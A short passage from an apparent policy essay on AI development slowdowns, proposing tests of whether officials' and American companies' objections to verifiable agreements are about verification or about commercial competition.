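Pessimism about agreements is the simplest to test, using the adversarial trials of verification tools described earlier. If the tools pass and officials who called a deal unverifiable still oppose one, verification was not their main objection.

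The clearest test of the commercial explanation would be for Chinese labs to accept a slowdown that the Americans could check. American companies could then no longer say that China would overtake them if they slowed down. If they still continued at full speed, the reason would probably be competition with each other, as it had been before.
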